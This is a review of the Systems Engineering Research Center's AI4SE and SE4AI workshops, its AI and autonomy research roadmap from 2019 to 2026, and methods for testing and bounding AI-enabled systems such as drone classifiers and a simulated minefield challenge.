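# The AI4SE and SE4AI workshops and research roadmap of the Systems Engineering Research Center

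## The Systems Engineering Research Center and its workshops, 2020 to 2026

Systems engineering is the discipline of defining, designing, integrating, testing and sustaining a complex system as a whole, from first need to retirement. For a surveillance drone, one team might design the airframe, another the radio, and a third the steering software. The systems engineers work out what users need the drone to do, turn that into requirements, assign functions to the parts, check that the parts work together, and stay with the design through years of repair and upgrade. A 2026 call for papers in *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the field's professional society, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), divides this lifecycle into definition, development and deployment, with maintenance and re-engineering under deployment.

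Engineers spend much of their effort checking the drone. They verify it by comparing it with its specification, and validate it by establishing that it does what its users need. Defense programs use the term test and evaluation for gathering and judging evidence of how a system performs, including in realistic use. The aim is assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave as required. Engineers increasingly record this work in linked data and models instead of documents, a practice called digital engineering. They often build the record around a system model, a formal, machine-readable description of the system's parts, functions and requirements, commonly written in the language SysML.

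This scheme is hard to apply to a component that learns from data. If the drone picks out vehicles with a classifier trained on images, no engineer has written down the rule that separates a truck from a shed, so nobody can check that rule against a specification. The drone is then an AI-enabled system, meaning that at least one of its functions depends on an AI component. Engineers can expect the classifier to perform acceptably only within a certain range of conditions, called its operating envelope, and fresh snow may take the drone outside it.

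Zoe Szajnfarber, Tom McDermott and Valerie Sitterle of the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), which runs the workshops, use a drone as an example in INSIGHT. They argue that if the developers freeze the parameters of the drone's classifier before delivery, acceptance testing may change little, and the differences appear in design and after fielding. Generative AI tools are harder because people of very mixed experience use them directly and no surrounding physics dampens odd behavior. The three also think much of the alarm about AI is misdirected, because aerospace and defense systems have relied on non-deterministic algorithms for decades. That argument is reasonable for the frozen classifier but weaker for a component that keeps learning in the field.

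Two labels divide the subject. AI4SE, AI for systems engineering, is the use of AI to do or support systems engineering work, such as drafting requirements or building a system model from text. SE4AI, systems engineering for AI, is the use of systems engineering methods to design, test and sustain systems that contain AI. (Software researchers use "AI4SE" for AI in software engineering, which is a different field.)

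### The sponsors and the origin of the series

SERC is a network of universities led by Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey. The US Defense Department, its main customer, founded it in 2008 and sponsors it as a University Affiliated Research Center. The department maintains long-term relationships with these university centers for research it considers essential, and can give them work without putting every task out to competition.

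SERC's partner in the workshops is the Systems Engineering Directorate of the US Army DEVCOM Armaments Center, which develops weapons and ammunition. At the first workshop, Roshan Patel of the directorate described an 18-month effort to refine systems engineering methods for AI, according to SERC's report, *RESEARCH WORKSHOP*.

In INSIGHT, McDermott, SERC's chief technology officer, traces the labels AI4SE and SE4AI to a session on the future of systems engineering at INCOSE's International Workshop in January 2019. That year, INCOSE formed an AI working group, and SERC published its first set of research roadmaps, which SERC later described as offering only a framework for AI and autonomy. In early 2020, INSIGHT published what McDermott counts as version 1 of the AI roadmap. SERC and INCOSE then held two workshops with the Association for the Advancement of AI under the title "AI meets Systems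 Engineering". The first AI4SE and SE4AI workshop with the Army took place online on October 28-29, 2020, and its discussions informed the next draft of the roadmap.

### Seven workshops in figures

Nearly all the figures below come from SERC or from people who work for it. For the first three years, the theme column lists the main topics.

| Year | Place | Theme | Attendance | Abstracts | Presentations |
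|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, October 28-29 | Online | Defining the shared problems of AI and systems engineering | over 200 registered | about 20 | 15 |
| 2021, October 20-21 | Online | Verification and validation; resilience over the lifecycle | — | about 20 | — |
| 2022, September 21-22 | Stevens Institute, Hoboken, and online | Agility and data | — | 34 | 17 |
| 2023, September 27-28 | George Washington University, Washington | Balancing Opportunity and Risk | almost 200 | 69 or 72 | 24 |
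| 2024, September 17-18 | George Mason University, Arlington | Safer AI-Enabled Complex Systems | almost 200 | 74 | 40 |
| 2025, September 17-18 | George Washington University and online | Systems Engineering AI That Works | more than 250 | 83 or about 94 | 60 |
| 2026, September 22-23 | George Washington University and online | Speed and Innovation | — | 24% more than in 2025 | 60 planned |

Sources disagree on the 2025 abstract count. Megan Clifford of Stevens, who reviewed the series for INSIGHT, gives a record 83. SERC's *6th AI4SE Workshop Takes Collaborative Approach to Assuring Transformation* (2025) quotes Szajnfarber, SERC's chief scientist, telling the opening session that proposals had risen 27% from the year before. The previous year's count was 74, so a 27% rise would give 94, while 83 would be a rise of only 12%. Neither source explains the difference. The organizers may have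 counted at different dates or left out one kind of submission.

The sources differ less on 2023, for which SERC's report on the 2024 workshop gives 69 abstracts and McDermott gave 72. His figure appears in SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop Explores Synergy Between AI and Systems Engineering* (2023), along with his counts for the earlier years. His "about 20" for "the first two years" presumably means 20 in each. The sources also disagree on the date of the 2022 workshop. SERC's event page, *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2022*, puts it a day later than SERC's notice of the workshop report, *2022 AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop Highlights Importance of Agility and Data* (2023).

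Interest has grown on any of these counts, though less steeply than the program has. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of talks went from 24 to 60, while abstracts rose by somewhere between 15% and 36%. The organizers found room for about one proposal in three in 2023 and for roughly two in three in 2025. Much of the growth in talks, then, came from a longer program. (A separate online meeting took some of the overflow in 2023, so the contrast is a little less sharp than it looks.)

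Attendance has changed even less. Over 200 people from more than 70 organizations registered for the first workshop, which required no travel. The 2025 figure of more than 250 also counts registrations and includes online participants. SERC closed registration that year because the event sold out, so demand may have been higher.

Clifford's review is the only account of the whole series, and she describes a field that matured over time. In her reading, the 2020 meeting set out the problems, and the 2021 agenda turned to verification, validation and resilience. In 2022 the organizers sorted the talks into AI4SE and SE4AI tracks, although the 2020 agenda already had a session under each label. Trust became prominent in 2023 and responsible deployment in 2024. By 2025, she writes, the question was how to make AI-supported engineering work traceable and auditable in practice, and the organizers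 added two hands-on sessions. She concludes that AI and systems engineering are no longer separable disciplines.

Clifford relies mostly on agendas, themes and counts, which are good evidence of what the organizers chose for the program and what people wanted to present. They are weak evidence that engineering practice has changed, because she does not follow any method from a talk into a fielded system. She also writes from the university that leads SERC, in an issue that McDermott and Szajnfarber edited.

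Her review does not cover the 2026 workshop, whose keynote speakers were Rocio Bauer, from the Army's acquisition office, and Tara Sinclair, an economist at George Washington University, according to SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2026*. One panel covered tools and another covered education. A third included people from outside defense, among them a regional medical director from Kaiser Permanente and the head of FinRegLab. Eight teams demonstrated software, much of it AI assistants for building system models. First-time submitters sent in 55% of the abstracts, according to SERC's *7th AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop to Showcase 60 Technical Presentations and More* (2026).

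It is unclear how many people attended the 2026 workshop. SERC's event page gives no attendance figure, and on November 2, 2026, its overview of the series, *AI4SE & SE4AI Research Application Workshop*, linked to recap reports for 2022 through 2025 but not for 2026. The delay is not unusual, since SERC announced the reports on the 2021 and 2022 meetings in the February after each.

### Who takes part

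Of the 15 talks in the first program, in 2020, ten came from universities, three from teams led by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, and two from the Armaments Center. MITRE also supplied a keynote speaker and one of the five workshop leads. By 2024 SERC listed 31 presenting organizations, including NASA's Langley center, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Booz Allen Hamilton. Szajnfarber, who is also a professor at George Washington University, has chaired the event since 2024.

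Companies that build or sell AI have had a growing role as speakers at the workshops. In 2025, a Palantir executive joined Lockheed Martin and SAIC on the industry panel, and Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy operations, gave a keynote. According to SERC's 2025 report, she described her company's safety work as a layered system in which each layer backs up the others, and said that more than 400 outside experts test each new model for weaknesses. In a 2024 keynote, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, was much more critical of the industry. By SERC's account, she said that many AI-first organizations had not done proper systems engineering to test their products and often relied on simulation alone to save time and money.

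The mix of attendees changed between 2024 and 2025. According to registration data in the two reports, government attendees made up 28% of the audience in 2024, while government and military attendees together made up 16% in 2025. Industry rose from 30% to 38% and academia from 33% to 39%. Federally funded research and development centers, such as those MITRE operates, fell from 9% to 7%. The government share could have fallen partly because the 2025 event was larger, but the rough head count also fell, from about 55 people to about 40. Attendees chose their own category when they registered, and two years of data are too few to show a trend. Still, the workshop exists largely to get research into Army programs, and fewer of the people who run such programs attended in 2025.

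The 2021 workshop was by invitation and open only to US citizens (SERC, 2021). The organizers kept the citizenship rule in 2022, when they moved to a hybrid format. By 2025, non-citizens could register. In 2026, they could attend in person or online if they submitted security documents beforehand and gained clearance, according to the registration notice for SERC's *AI4SE & SE4AI Workshop 2026*.

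SERC and INCOSE ran separate virtual workshops on October 11-12, 2023 and November 6-7, 2024 for people far from the in-person meetings. The 2023 virtual workshop followed what SERC called overwhelming interest in that year's Washington meeting, and it drew an international group. SERC reported that more than 50 people presented across the two 2023 events. SERC does not count the virtual workshops in its numbering, so the 2025 meeting was the "sixth".

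### How a workshop becomes a report

The organizers choose talks from submitted abstracts. In 2021 and again for the 2024 virtual workshop, SERC required speakers to have both their abstracts and slides approved for public release. The public record therefore leaves out work that the military or a contractor prefers not to release, and the amount of such work is unknown. SERC posts the slides on the event page and publishes a free, unclassified report some months later.

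The 2020 and 2025 reports summarize each talk, usually in a paragraph or two. The 2024 report covers the keynotes and panels, then lists the presenting organizations and refers readers to the slides. None of the three has a named author, but each closes with thanks from "the organizers" and a list of their names. In 2025, the hosts were SERC's executive director, Dinesh Verma, and the Army directorate's head, Edward Bauer. Szajnfarber, McDermott, Sitterle and the Army's Al Stanbury led the technical committee. The reports seem to be the hosts' own accounts of their event. The summaries generally relay what speakers claimed, with little sign that anyone checked it.

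The 2025 report opens with two lists of key points, one for AI4SE and one for SE4AI, which SERC says were "partially generated by Google's Gemini generative AI tools". A later list on the Army and SERC perspectives has the same notice. SERC does not indicate which sentences the software generated.

The lists also present points as equally well supported when the evidence behind them differs. One key point is that testers must move to proactive stress testing and "optimization-based falsification", a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Both the term and the argument closely match the summary of one talk, by Jon Vigil of OptTek Systems, on methods his own team had developed with Army money. In the list, the point reads as a settled requirement for the whole field. The talk summaries and slides are a better guide to what any one team did.

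In its *AI4SE SE4AI 2026 Call for Submissions* (2026), SERC announced that the workshop would work with INCOSE's journal *Systems Engineering* on a special issue for the first time. The issue may soon offer a more demanding route to publication, because the journal sends submissions to outside reviewers, who can request revisions.

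## The research roadmap and how it changed from 2019 to 2026

Alongside the workshops, SERC has a research roadmap for AI and autonomy, a one-page chart of the capabilities that systems engineers would need to build and maintain systems that learn in use. SERC has revised the chart several times since 2019.

### How to read the roadmap

SERC defines most of the chart's items in SERC's *Research Roadmaps 2019-2020* (2019). The AI page in that document is newer than the title suggests, because SERC updated it in 2021. Five lines of development run from the current state of practice toward one long-term goal, and each line holds a set of capabilities:

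- AI technology has seven. They include explainability, uncertainty quantification (working out how unsure a prediction is, and why) and defenses against inputs designed to fool a model.
- Automation and human-machine teaming has six, which concern the system around the AI component. AI risk analysis, for instance, means connecting the risks of the whole system to the software modules behind them.
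- Augmented engineering has six, all of them uses of AI by engineers, such as turning plain language into formal models.
- Digital engineering has eight, covering the data and models on which the other lines depend. One is data and model governance, which means controlling models and their data over the whole lifecycle so that engineers can reuse them for new purposes.
- Workforce and culture has nine, from data engineering to cognitive engineering. SERC defines the items on the other four lines but not these.

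The lines pass through three stages, which SERC calls waves. In the first, AI systems become transparent, so that developers and users can see how the systems reach decisions. In the second, systems learn but stay robust and predictable enough for critical uses. In the third, systems adapt to their surroundings while in use, and trust between people and machines becomes critical. The end goal is human-machine co-learning, in which people and machines change their behavior over time by learning from or alongside each other.

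Explainability belongs mainly to the transparent stage. In its 2020 workshop report, SERC also assigned to that stage a better understanding of the training data, the development tools and the user interface. With the drone that picks out vehicles using an image classifier, the operator might see which part of an image led the classifier to report a truck, and an engineer might see which images trained it. At the robust stage, the operator and the drone make decisions together, so the operator also needs to know how uncertain a classification is and whether the drone has left its operating envelope. At the adaptive stage, the classifier changes in the field. An explanation that the operator learned in training may no longer fit, and SERC expects trust to come from continued interaction instead. Other items on the same line of the chart, such as uncertainty quantification and lifecycle adaptation,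 address these later needs.

The kind of explanation people need also depends on their job. *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap* (McDermott, 2024), a set of slides from July 2024, contrasts a computer scientist who wants to see the mathematics, a pilot who wants the system to agree with them often enough, and an evaluator who wants to certify that the system is safe.

In *Digital Engineering and AI*, his slides for the 2021 workshop, McDermott illustrates co-learning with an imagined incident from INCOSE's Future of Systems Engineering initiative. A power glitch in San Francisco knocks the city's traffic sensors out of time with the command center. Overnight, automated processes run thousands of simulations but fail to reproduce the fault. An AI system then calls a meeting of engineering teams in several countries, with machine translation between English and Japanese. The New York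 team changes the simulation so that it reproduces the fault, another automated system changes the software, and the team in Japan approves the update by noon. The engineers have discovered a weakness, and the simulation now matches the city more closely. SERC argues that most current systems engineering practice does not support a lifecycle like this, in which the design keeps changing after delivery. On a later slide, McDermott asks whether anyone will be able to trust so much automation.

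### The versions from 2019 to 2024

SERC's Research Council, a group of senior researchers from its member universities, drew up the first roadmaps over five months in 2019. The four roadmaps covered digital engineering, speed of development, security, and AI and autonomy. SERC published them on November 18, 2019, according to its *Research Roadmaps* (2019). SERC rated the maturity of capabilities on a four-level scale: "research needed", "projects underway", "transition needed" and "transitioned", where transition means moving research into practice.

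The AI roadmap was the least developed of the four. SERC admits on its undated web page *Research Roadmaps* that it "cannot yet define a concrete roadmap" in this area. Instead, it sorts the research along a curve of technological innovation, from high-level design methods through requirements and simulation to operational testing. The admission probably dates from 2019. The page also lists the five lines, but SERC seems to have pasted that list in later from the 2020 workshop report, since it still contains a stray "10." from the report's numbering.

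The roadmap reached INCOSE's members in the March 2020 issue of *INSIGHT*. In that issue, *AI4SE and SE4AI* (McDermott, DeLaurentis and colleagues, 2020) presented the Research Council's 2019 work under those two labels. SERC (2020) lists eight other articles in the issue and describes them all as research on challenges in the roadmap.

The second version followed the two 2020 workshops with the Association for the Advancement of AI. It became an introductory chapter of the book *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence*, as McDermott, Pepe and Clifford (2024), in *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap 2023*, recount. McDermott later wrote that those workshops introduced the idea of a chatbot as an assistant to systems engineers. "Cognitive assistants" and "conversational data entry" were both on the chart by 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, which is a point in the roadmap's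 favor. (McDermott and colleagues date the first version to 2020 and its publication to early 2021. Both dates look like slips, because the INSIGHT article went online on April 15, 2020, and described work done in 2019.)

The next revision appears in McDermott's *SE in the Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), slides for a talk that SERC's *AI4SE 2023 Virtual Agenda* (2023) lists for that year's virtual workshop. The chart, titled "2023 SERC Roadmap", has nine labels that the 2021 chart lacked:

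- transparency
- standards of trust
- AI flexibility
- risk to mission
- team situational awareness
- testbeds for human-AI teams
- machine learning agents in design
- AI system design
- AI in the digital twin (a virtual copy of a system that updates from the same data as the real one)

The AI chart now also shows the four-level maturity scale. AI risk analysis and data and model governance were already on the chart in 2021 and remain there.

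McDermott's slides from July 2024 contain a "2024" roadmap with the same items as the 2023 roadmap. The changes came in October, when McDermott showed a new workforce line to a defense industry audience. He had replaced cognitive engineering and interdisciplinary approaches with shared human-AI expertise, individualized education with unlimited access, and a joint item for engineering, the humanities and the social sciences.

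### How much came out of the workshops

INSIGHT published the first version of the roadmap in March 2020, seven months before the October workshop, so the workshop could not have shaped it. SERC's report on the workshop nevertheless says that the talks and discussions "helped drive the initial development of the roadmap". SERC may have meant only the revision, which the workshop could have shaped. McDermott's 2021 slides label the INSIGHT chart "Initial Roadmap" and then show a newer one. But McDermott and colleagues credit the second version to the workshops with the Association for the Advancement of AI, and SERC's report does not connect any item on the chart to a particular talk or discussion.

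The two influences would be hard to separate because the same people were involved in both. Four of the INSIGHT article's five authors took part in the first Army workshop. McDermott and Peter Beling helped lead it, and Daniel DeLaurentis and Mark Blackburn gave talks.

At the end of the 2020 workshop, the organizers collected participants' ideas for further work. One was an AI test bed where researchers could create and manipulate data sets. By 2023 the roadmap chart had an item for test beds, but they were for human-AI teams. Participants also wanted ethics built into the engineering process, but none of the charts from 2021 to 2024 has an item on ethics by name. They broadly agreed that workforce development should be a priority. It has its own line on the chart, the one whose items SERC left undefined.

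The roadmap also influenced the workshops. One of the main topics of the 2021 workshop, "lifecycle adaptation & resilience", combines the names of two items on the chart.

The evidence that the later workshops shaped the roadmap is stronger. McDermott and colleagues attribute the 2023 update to the four Army workshops held from 2020 to 2023, and several of the new items match topics discussed there. The 2023 workshop had tracks on trustworthy AI and human-AI teaming, and the revised chart includes standards of trust and team situational awareness. Some of the new items may instead have come from a set of goals for human-AI teams that McDermott's slides compare with the roadmap and label "NAE", apparently the National Academy of Engineering. Pepe and Hutchison (2023), in *AI4SE and SE4AI*, write that the workshops give the roadmap "critical direction", but Pepe helped lead the first workshop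 and co-wrote the paper on the 2023 update, so this is an insider's judgment. The workshops probably helped SERC revise and extend a roadmap whose basic direction its own researchers had already set.

### The 2026 framing: two feedback loops

In INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle divide the field into five parts: AI4SE, SE4AI, a feedback loop in each direction, and workforce development.

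The loop from SE4AI to AI4SE starts when engineers use AI tools in their daily work. They can then treat that work as a system and use their system design methods to decide which tasks are still needed and whether a person or a machine should do each one. The loop from AI4SE to SE4AI starts with the new tasks that AI-enabled systems create. Such a system may face far more situations than people could write tests for, so engineers use AI to generate tests and help run them.

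The three explain the first loop with the example of a medical clinic. A doctor reviews a patient's chart, checks vital signs, listens to the symptoms, makes a diagnosis, may order tests, prescribes treatment and writes notes. At the individual level, AI helps with one of these tasks, for example by transcribing the conversation. At the workflow level, the clinic redesigns the whole visit around AI tools and judges the result by how well the visit served that patient.

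The work system is the clinic as a whole, with many patients competing for the same staff. Its managers decide how many appointments to hold back for urgent cases, whose tests come first, and whether patients always see the same doctor. AI can change those tradeoffs. Nurses with AI support might do the first assessment and leave only the difficult cases to doctors. That arrangement depends on how the clinic divides the work, so better transcription of each visit would not lead anyone to it.

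The fourth level is the workforce, meaning what people must know and do once their work has changed. The original clinic example does not cover this level, but nurses in the new arrangement would presumably need to learn when to overrule the software. The second loop would also apply if the clinic used AI to invent unusual patients and test the assessment tool on them before relying on it.

Szajnfarber and her colleagues think that traditional evaluation methods still work when AI improves a single task, but that larger redesigns will probably need new ones. That seems right, and it is a useful warning against justifying a reorganization with figures on time saved per task. Much of the research on redesigning work describes past transitions, and they call it "fairly early stage". They also note that organizations have adopted AI widely but so far gained limited value from it. They attribute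 this to organizations not having redesigned their work, which is plausible, but they offer no measured case of a redesign that succeeded.

The new framing is simpler than the old chart and leaves out some of what it contained. The authors promise a roadmap in their abstract, but the article lists 20 research needs without stages or maturity ratings. Workforce is one of the new framing's five parts, as it was one of the old chart's five lines. The authors mention co-learning only briefly, suggesting that self-driving systems able to update their knowledge as they encounter new scenes may bring it closer.

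### The roadmap as a plan

The roadmap is a weak planning tool because the AI page gives no dates, owners, budgets or test for when a capability is complete. SERC acknowledges some of this by calling the roadmap "notional". It also says that the capabilities in its roadmaps include other researchers' work and its sponsors' priorities, so it has not promised to deliver them all.

The maturity scale comes closest to a measure of progress, but SERC describes the ratings as its own assessment and gives no criteria for moving an item from one level to the next. Some of the definitions are also too loose to support such criteria. In the 2021 roadmap, "calibrating trust" means AI systems that adapt themselves while keeping to strict safety, security and policy constraints. McDermott's slides from the same year define "AI resilience" in almost the same words. A reader cannot tell from these definitions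 whether the two items are distinct or when either would be complete.

SERC's technical plan for 2019 to 2023 is the source for funding and timing. A draft from January 2019 (SERC, 2019) made AI and autonomy one of SERC's three missions and explained how core funding would work. Each research topic would get its initial level of funding for two years and then lose about 20% a year through 2023. The cuts were meant to push researchers to find other sponsors, and the money saved would pay for new projects. This budgeting rule applies to research topics, not to the items on the chart. The sums were modest, since SERC's awards for all its work in fiscal year 2018 came to about $10 million, half of it core funding.

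In 2024, McDermott told SERC's annual research review that the five-year plan and strategy was "currently documented in a set of research roadmaps" (SERC, 2024). If the roadmaps now serve as the plan, their lack of dates and budgets matters more than it did in 2019. The closest thing to a deadline is in McDermott's introduction to the 2026 INSIGHT issue. He expects AI to transform systems engineering workflows by 2030, though he also writes that anyone predicting what AI will look like in 2030 would be wrong.

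SERC's sponsor seems to find the format useful. In *SEMOD Pain Points and Roadmaps* (2023), a report on modernizing systems engineering, SERC says it produced the roadmaps in the same style at the sponsor's request. Those roadmaps at least separate short-term from long-term work. The AI roadmap is better read as a research agenda, a shared list of topics in a rough order. It can help someone choose a research project or check a program for gaps, but not predict what will be ready by the time they need it.

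### A 2026 review of the literature

In the June 2026 preprint *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration*, Bank, Herber and Bradley instead review what the field has published. They divide the field's history into a foundational phase, an applied phase and a turn toward large language models, based on their own reading of the core papers. They say that their views on where the community agrees and where gaps remain are opinions.

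They also carried out a more systematic review, comparing how human experts and six AI models judged the relevance of 1,712 INSIGHT articles and 889 SERC publications. They identify five critical research gaps from the results, but the abstract doesn't list the gaps or the rate of agreement. They have released the agreement data and a web application where readers can compare their own ratings with those of the humans and the models.

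The public data make this review easier to check than the roadmap, which does not explain how its items were chosen. But the raters' agreement on relevance shows only that they recognize the same topic, not that the work is good or that a gap is important. A bigger limitation is that all 2,601 items come from INCOSE's magazine or from SERC, so an apparent gap may be a subject that machine learning researchers have covered thoroughly elsewhere.

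The review is not fully independent of SERC either. Sinan Bank, presumably the preprint's first author, wrote an article with McDermott and two others for the June 2026 issue of INSIGHT, which McDermott co-edited. The preprint's subtitle, "A Decade Looking Back and Forward", closely follows that issue's title.

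## Engineering, testing and monitoring a system that learns

The roadmap lists research topics, but someone delivering a learning system needs to make decisions in sequence. The workshops and their papers include material on five of these decisions: what kind of system it is, where it can be relied on, how to test it, what to leave to people, and when to re-engineer it.

### What kind of system it is

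In INCOSE's magazine *INSIGHT*, Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle discuss systems whose AI parameters developers freeze before delivery, generative AI tools that people use directly, and systems that learn in operation. An acceptance test proves something different for each of these three types.

A frozen image classifier in a drone does not change after it is tested, so an ordinary acceptance test is enough as long as the conditions of use resemble those of the test. When conditions change, the classifier keeps producing labels, but more of them are wrong.

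Testers of a generative tool cannot list its inputs in advance, because users can type anything. The tool may give a fluent but false answer, or a user may get the tool to do something it should refuse. Testers have to sample many kinds of users and requests, and test the guardrails along with the model. Some evaluators now use language models to score the results. SERC reports that Matthew Kuan Johnson, the Defense Department's chief of responsible AI, described such models as powerful accelerators in his 2025 keynote but saw methodological risks in substituting them for evaluation.

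If the drone learns in operation, its next update replaces the version that passed the acceptance test. The test therefore also has to cover what the system may learn from, how far its behavior may change, and who can restore an earlier version. A program that does not need the drone to learn in the field has good reason to freeze the parameters and release updates in tested batches.

Engineers disagree about how much of this is new. The three SERC authors report that many systems engineers think the alarm is misdirected. SERC's report on the 2024 workshop stresses the limits of traditional methods when a system may change its behavior as it gains experience in operation.

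In her keynote there, Missy Cummings criticized AI companies' testing, using self-driving cars as her example. According to SERC's summary, she said that AI handles standard behavior well but struggles with the unusual. She said that other drivers rear-end self-driving cars at twice the rate of traditional cars, partly because some self-driving cars brake sharply due to hallucinations. She also said that self-driving cars often do better than distracted rideshare drivers but are far less safe than the average driver. The summary gives no data for these comparisons, which are now two years old.

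The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cummings wanted formal systems engineering in the testing and certification of AI, and she was complaining that companies neglect it. Her example is still a reason for caution about frozen systems, because a car can meet a street scene that nobody tested even if its software has not changed since the test. The traditional approach seems sound in outline, but engineers need a better way to specify which conditions a test result covers.

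### Where it can be relied on

At the 2020 workshop, Tyler Cody, Erin Lanus and Sachin Shetty proposed measuring a model's operating envelope by transfer distance, combinatorial coverage and combinatorial set difference. According to SERC's report, they aimed to anticipate drops in performance in new environments and to guide improvements. The summary omits the formulas, which members of the team published soon afterwards.

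Transfer distance is a measure of how far the data in the new setting differ from the training data. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, define it as a function that takes the probability distributions of the two settings and returns a number. One version, the Hellinger distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The measure matters because of a rough inequality from learning theory:

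error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + transfer distance + a constant for the model's complexity

In the paper's military example, a network that detected aircraft in overhead images was right about 98% of the time in Southern California, but only about 85% of the time in Northern California. Using another distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the researchers found that batches of southern images lay 5.60 apart on average, while southern and northern batches lay 5.97 apart. They suggest that operators use such figures in "go, no go" decisions. But the distance rose by only 7% while the error rate rose about sevenfold, so an operator who saw only the distances could easily have deployed the system.

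The other two measures count combinations of conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage as the number of combinations that appear in a data set divided by the number of valid combinations. It defines the set difference, which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced, as the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. Engineers choose how many conditions to combine at a time, and pairs are the simplest choice.

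Suppose the drone's engineers describe each scene by terrain (desert, city or forest), time (day or night) and weather (clear or rain). They train the classifier on every kind of daytime scene. The army then wants to use the drone over desert and city on clear nights.

| Kind of pair | Possible | Seen in training | Present in deployment | Present but never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and time | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
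| Terrain and weather | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Time and weather | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

Training covers 11 of the 16 pairs, or 69%. But it misses 3 of the 5 pairs in the drone's deployment, a set difference of 60%. The missing pairs are desert at night, city at night and clear weather at night.

The most important limitation of these figures is that neither measures how often the classifier makes mistakes. They also don't account for conditions that the engineers left off the list, such as snow. They record only whether a pair is present, so a single image of a rainy desert counts as much as ten thousand. The classifier could also see every pair but only half the scenes, because six well-chosen scenes out of the possible twelve would cover all 16 pairs.

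Cody and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check the link between new pairs and errors. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 17%. It did much better on rotated images whose pairs had all appeared in training, reading 49% of them correctly at 45 degrees, compared with 18% of images with at least one new pair. The method is therefore useful for finding hard test cases, but the network can still fail on covered cases, since it read only 21% of them correctly at 90 degrees.

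The overall score was a poorer guide to accuracy. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training, calculated as in the drone example, stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle while accuracy fell sharply. Only the reverse figure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. That relationship disappeared when the researchers removed one of their four factors, which they had added because it depends on rotation. They write that their results "clearly refute" earlier criticism that coverage does not correlate with test error, which is too strong a claim to base on one simple data set and factors chosen with the test in mind. Two of the factors also came from the digit's correct label, which a system in the field would not have.

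For now, the pair counts are most useful for identifying gaps. They show the drone's engineers that they need night images, but not how badly the drone would perform without them.

### How to test it

Laura Freeman set out principles for testing AI in *INSIGHT* in March 2020. According to Cody and Beling's summary in INCOSE's 2026 issue, an AI system's decisions must still be testable, repeatable and auditable, but the methods must broaden to deal with dependence on data, probabilistic performance, new kinds of failure and a wider range of operating conditions.

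Under a traditional requirement, the drone might have to find 95% of the vehicles in an agreed set of images, and it would pass or fail once. The SERC report on 2024 favors predicting performance in changing environments and testing continuously. The drone's testers would estimate how often it will miss a vehicle on a rainy night, and repeat the estimate whenever the model, the sensor or the theater of operations changes.

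SERC's 2025 report adds stress testing and a deliberate search for failures. In a stress test, engineers might thicken simulated fog until the classifier fails, to find its failure threshold. In a deliberate search, they write down a safety assumption, such as "the drone never labels a school bus as a truck", and score each simulated scene by how close the drone comes to violating it. An optimization program then adjusts the light, angle and distance to worsen the score until the drone fails or time runs out. This finds rare failures faster than random testing. If the search finds no failure, the drone could still fail in scenes that the search didn't try or the simulator doesn't reproduce accurately.

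The same report recommends formal qualification for agents that learn by reinforcement (trial, error and reward). Its example is the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process, which simulates problems such as sensor failures to establish an agent's robustness, safety bounds and operating limits before deployment. The outline is sensible, but it comes from the report's key points, which are partly AI-generated and include no pass marks or results.

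Cody and Beling argue that the scope of testing has grown since Freeman wrote, from a model inside a system in 2020 to the whole system over its lifecycle by 2025, including the people and organizations around it. They expect that by 2030 AI will also generate many of the requirements, code and tests, so evaluators will have to examine the process that produced them. Cody and Beling want linked records of where data came from, how the system performed and under what conditions, and how its parts connect, instead of a single summary document for each model.

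Cody and Beling's most practical warning is that tests written by AI may "merely restate nominal behavior". A thousand generated tests of the drone in daylight would still cover only 11 of the 16 pairs. Freeman's principles still apply here, since a generated test can't be audited if nobody can trace it to a requirement. The 2030 part is a forecast, and they give no example of a program that has tested a system this way.

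### What to leave to people

Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle also want testers to include the interactions between people and AI in the "unit under test". Two projects that used the same simulated minefield show why.

The first was the Trusted AI Challenge, a student competition that SERC ran with the Armaments Center over three semesters. Six university teams had to design a system to guide troops through a minefield using drones and ground vehicles. An AI detector and a human expert estimated where the mines were, and the reliability of both varied with terrain, visibility and weather. The detector had been trained in conditions that did not fully match those of the mission, and the teams could not retrain or modify it. They had to design a trustworthy system around it, as engineers often do with components they buy.

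Teams began with a table of the detector's accuracy at each location, then used a simulation, and finally used one with more sensors and explicit lethality. Seven judges scored the teams on twelve criteria, from the use of quantitative methods to the feasibility of further development. The organizers dropped each team's highest and lowest scores before combining the rest.

The designs varied a good deal:

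- The University of Virginia, one of the top teams, rewarded its navigation software for safe progress. It tracked how often the ground vehicle entered areas where detection accuracy was below 50%.
- Purdue let its system try out different divisions of work and learn from the results. It came to favor the human on rocky and swampy ground and the AI on sandy and wooded ground.
- Stevens ran thousands of random scenarios and kept logs so that people could review the AI's decisions after a mission.
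- Virginia Tech wrote trust requirements into the standard development process and checked them with human operators in the loop.

The organizers' article in INCOSE's magazine reports that the Stevens system was more efficient and resilient than people working alone, but it gives no scores or effect sizes for any team. Faculty from the competing universities helped write the article, and it reports no trial with soldiers. The challenge produced useful design ideas but did not establish which work best. Virginia's measure depends on knowing where the detector is unreliable, which is hard to determine outside a simulation.

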